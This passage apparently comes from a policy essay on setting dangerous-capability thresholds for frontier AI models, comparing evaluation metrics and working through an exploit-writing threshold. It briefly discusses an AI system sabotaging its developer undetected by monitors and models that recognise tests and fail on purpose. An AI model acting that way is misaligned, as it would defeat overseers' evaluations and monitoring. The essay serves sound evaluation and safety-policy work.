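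An AI system that tried to sabotage its developer would also risk being discovered. Anthropic points out that sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible. But a company may run a model in so many sessions that even very rare behaviour occurs. If the chance of unnoticed sabotage were one in a million per session and the company ran 100,000 sessions a day, unnoticed sabotage would happen about once every ten days.

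**Recognising success.** An attacker can easily tell whether an exploit works, because it either gives them access or doesn't. A plan for making a dangerous virus is much harder to judge. If a model gives a novice 100 plans and only one would work, the novice is little better off, because they can't tell which one it is and testing them all is impractical. A government programme with its own laboratories and experts would be better able to identify the working plan.

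The Mythos 5.2 system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, suggests that the model is not much help in choosing among its own plans. Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. Generating more plans is less useful if the model can't rank them.

Dangerous-capability thresholds should rest on realistic tests. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the AI Security Institute's (AISI) Zero Energy range with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results therefore don't show how the public version would perform. According to Thesis9, the quickest attack took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of compute. It would probably have taken longer and cost more with human defenders present.

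Switching off the safeguards is still the right way to test for a capability threshold. The threshold determines whether a model needs safeguards, so a developer can't use their presence to show that the model doesn't need them. Criminals may also get around the safeguards or steal the model. The lack of defenders in the test is a more serious gap if the threat is an attack on a guarded network, but not if the threat is someone writing exploits at home.

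Safeguards need to be tested separately from capabilities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in the model's biological abilities and no distinct jump. Its most important finding was that an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when the outer layer of biological filters was switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

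The four premises lead to different measurements for different threats:

| Threat | Can the attacker retry? | Can the attacker recognise success? | Measurement that should count most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits offline | Yes, cheaply | Yes | Cost per success at each severity tier |
| Breaking into one guarded network | Only a few times | Usually | Success in the first few attempts, against active defenders |
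| Mass fraud | Yes | Yes | Average success rate and cost per victim |
| Novices making biological weapons | Rarely | Rarely | Help given to human users |
| Sabotage by an AI system | Until someone notices | Not always | Rate of sabotage that monitors miss |
| Automating AI research | Yes | Sometimes | Cost compared with human staff, and pace of progress |

The argument is strongest for exploits written offline and weakest for biological weapons made by novices, where counting a model's best answers over many attempts could greatly exaggerate the danger.

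### Comparing the measurements

Each candidate measurement answers a different question, and a developer that wanted to avoid a threshold could distort any of them.

| Measurement | Question it answers | Main weakness | How to make a model look safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from single attempts | How often does the model succeed on this set of tasks? | Changes on the hardest tasks barely show | Fill the test with tasks that are far too hard |
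| Pass@k, with k stated | What could someone achieve in k tries? | Ignores the cost of failures and of finding the success | Choose a small k |
| Expected cost per success | Who could afford this? | Imprecise when successes are few | Use a wasteful harness or a poor spending limit |
| Highest severity tier reached | What is the worst the model has done? | One lucky or faulty result can decide it | Stop testing early |
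| Time horizon | How long a task can the model usually complete? | Leaves out rare successes on longer tasks | Set a small token budget |
| Help given to human users | How much better do people do with the model? | Slow, with few participants | Keep the trial short, or give the comparison group a strong rival model |

Some evaluators turn success rates into a capability level. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* groups tasks by difficulty, plots the success rate for each group and finds the difficulty at which the rate falls to a chosen figure, such as 10%. This is more informative than one average because easy tasks can't hide poor results on hard ones. However, it ignores success rates below the chosen figure. Two models whose rates fall to 10% at difficulty level four get the same capability level, even if one succeeds at 5% of level-five tasks and the other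 at 0.05%.

Irregular's advice on combining abilities is useful whichever measurement an evaluator chooses. An attacker can often reach the same goal by several routes, each requiring a different set of skills. A model poses the threat if it has all the skills for at least one route. Averaging its scores across skills could hide this. A model that is excellent at writing deceptive emails and poor at everything else may have the same average as one with just enough skill at each step of a complete attack.

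The highest tier a model reaches depends heavily on how many attempts the evaluator makes, so two honest evaluators could report different tiers for the same model. Readers can interpret the result only if they also know the number of attempts and how much was spent on each.

Studies of human users measure what matters most for many threats, but their results can support different conclusions. In two exercises for the Mythos 5.2 system card, quoted by Mowshowitz, teams had 16 hours to complete a demanding research task. In one exercise 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above three out of ten for feasibility.

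The model apparently saved people a lot of time without helping them produce a workable plan. The rise from 8.4 days to 15 might count as serious under a threshold based on time saved, but one based on feasible plans would show no such change. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its higher weapons threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company knew what result would have been high enough. He called such decisions ultimately "a function of vibes", but accepted that most turned out well.

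The participants' opinions are also weaker evidence than a controlled trial, in which some people use the model and others don't. A trial's result still depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Amazon's threshold concerns help beyond what other publicly available research and tools provide. If those tools include last month's AI models, each new model may add only a little. If each of ten successive models made people 1.3 times as effective as the one before, people would end up nearly 14 times as effective, although no single comparison would look alarming. Anthropic avoids this problem in its higher weapons threshold by comparing a model's help with a world in which people had only the best AI models of 2023.

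Anthropic also warns in the same policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. A model that recognises a test could fail on purpose, which would lower its average score, pass@k and time horizon. A working exploit that reads a random secret is much harder to fake, which is another reason to give confirmed successes more weight than failures.

Using several measurements makes cheating harder, but a developer with ten results and no rule for combining them can usually find some that are reassuring. For each threat, the developer should therefore decide before testing which results would be enough to cross the threshold.

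### False alarms and the burden on defenders

Critics of counting rare successes can object that one lucky result might trigger burdensome restrictions. If a model has a 0.01% chance of writing a serious exploit on each attempt, an evaluator who makes 5,000 attempts has a 39% chance of seeing at least one success. If any success were enough to cross the threshold, developers that tested more would cross it more often, which would give them a reason to test less.

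Requiring two successes would reduce the chance to 9%. A better solution is to fix the number of attempts in advance and base the decision on the success rate. A single success would then lead to more testing rather than immediate restrictions.

A success may also be genuine but harmless, for example if the model exploited an abandoned program, a target with its defences off, or a flaw that the evaluator planted. Independent experts can prevent most of these cases by choosing realistic targets and checking each success by hand, which is practical when successes are rare. Sorting successes into severity tiers also helps, because a crash that gives an attacker no control should not count towards a threshold for full control.

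The burden on defenders is harder to avoid, because blocking the skills needed to exploit a flaw often also blocks the work of finding and fixing it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. For a later version, Anthropic used a wider safety margin for cyberattacks and acknowledged that this blocked some legitimate uses.

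One reply is to limit who can use a model rather than what it can do. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version. This should protect many defenders, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may find it harder to qualify than a security company.

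Developers can still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI rated both of its GPT-6.2 models Critical for cyberattacks and released them with safeguards. Test results can also help defenders directly. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy tests, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

How much evidence a developer needs should depend on what it will do in response. Let P be the probability, given the test results, that the model is dangerous. A safeguard is worth adding if

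P × harm prevented > (1 − P) × cost of an unnecessary safeguard

The developer should act once P is above about 5% if the harm prevented is 20 times the harm an unnecessary safeguard would cause, or once P is above 50% if the two are equal. Extra monitoring does little harm, so one confirmed success may justify it, but withdrawing a model from millions of users requires much stronger evidence. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several companies already use graded thresholds, and that some measures take effect well before the risk becomes intolerable.

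People will dispute the estimates this rule depends on, particularly those of the harm. The rule still shows why the objection that "one success is only an anecdote" is weak when the response takes little effort and grows stronger as the response becomes more drastic.

### A worked threshold

All four premises are close to true for criminals who study newly published security fixes and write exploits before users install the updates, so a threshold based on rare successes is suitable in this case.

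Suppose research on criminal groups suggests that attacks would increase sharply if such exploits cost $1,000 each. That figure is invented, as are the other choices here, but a complete threshold could look like this:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Severity tier | The exploit runs the attacker's own code on the target, with the usual defences on |
| Targets | 630 recently fixed flaws, which an independent evaluator picks at random from widely used software and keeps private |
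| Attempts | One per flaw, with the model's safeguards off and the best available harness |
| Spending limit | The model works until it succeeds or has spent $100 |
| Dangerous level | A 10% success rate, or about $1,000 per exploit |
| Safety margin | Tenfold, so the developer must act at 1%, or about $10,000 per exploit |
| Decision | Three or more confirmed exploits cross the threshold |
| Confidence bound | With two or fewer, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is just under 1% |

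The test costs at most $63,000. As in the earlier comparison of 0.1% and 1%, requiring three successes in about 630 attempts keeps the chance of a wrong decision at either rate to about 5% or less. At the dangerous level of 10%, the evaluator would expect about 63 exploits, so the chance of missing the danger is negligible.

One attempt at each of 630 flaws is better here than ten attempts at each of 63, because with only 63 flaws, one or two easy ones could account for most of the successes, as they did in the Firefox test.

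The safety margin allows for attackers with better software, falling prices and better ways of using the model found after its release. If the price of compute halved and better software tripled the success rate, an exploit that had cost $10,000 would cost about $1,700, which is still above the dangerous level. Another twofold improvement would use up the margin, so the evaluator should repeat the test regularly.

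Past results provide a rough check on whether the threshold is sensible. With the standard defences on, Claude Mythos Preview's exploits worked on 5% of the ExploitGym tasks and Claude Opus 4.6's on none. At the same rates, Mythos Preview would produce about 32 exploits in the 630-flaw test and Opus 4.6 none, so only Mythos Preview would cross the threshold. The comparison is loose because ExploitGym limited time rather than spending, and the models first wrote their exploits with the defences off.

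The threshold covers criminals who will attack anyone running vulnerable software, but not someone determined to exploit one particular program, because a single attempt is almost no evidence of what that person could achieve with hundreds. An evaluator could add a second test of about 300 attempts on each of a few especially important programs, at a cost of $30,000 per program. If every attempt on a program failed, the upper limit on the model's success rate for that program would be 1%.

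Evaluators often have little time before a release. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. A test of this size might take about as long, because the 630 attempts could run at the same time and people would need to examine only the apparent successes. Preparing the targets would take much longer. The evaluator would need a steady supply of newly fixed flaws, because later models may learn the old ones from their training data.
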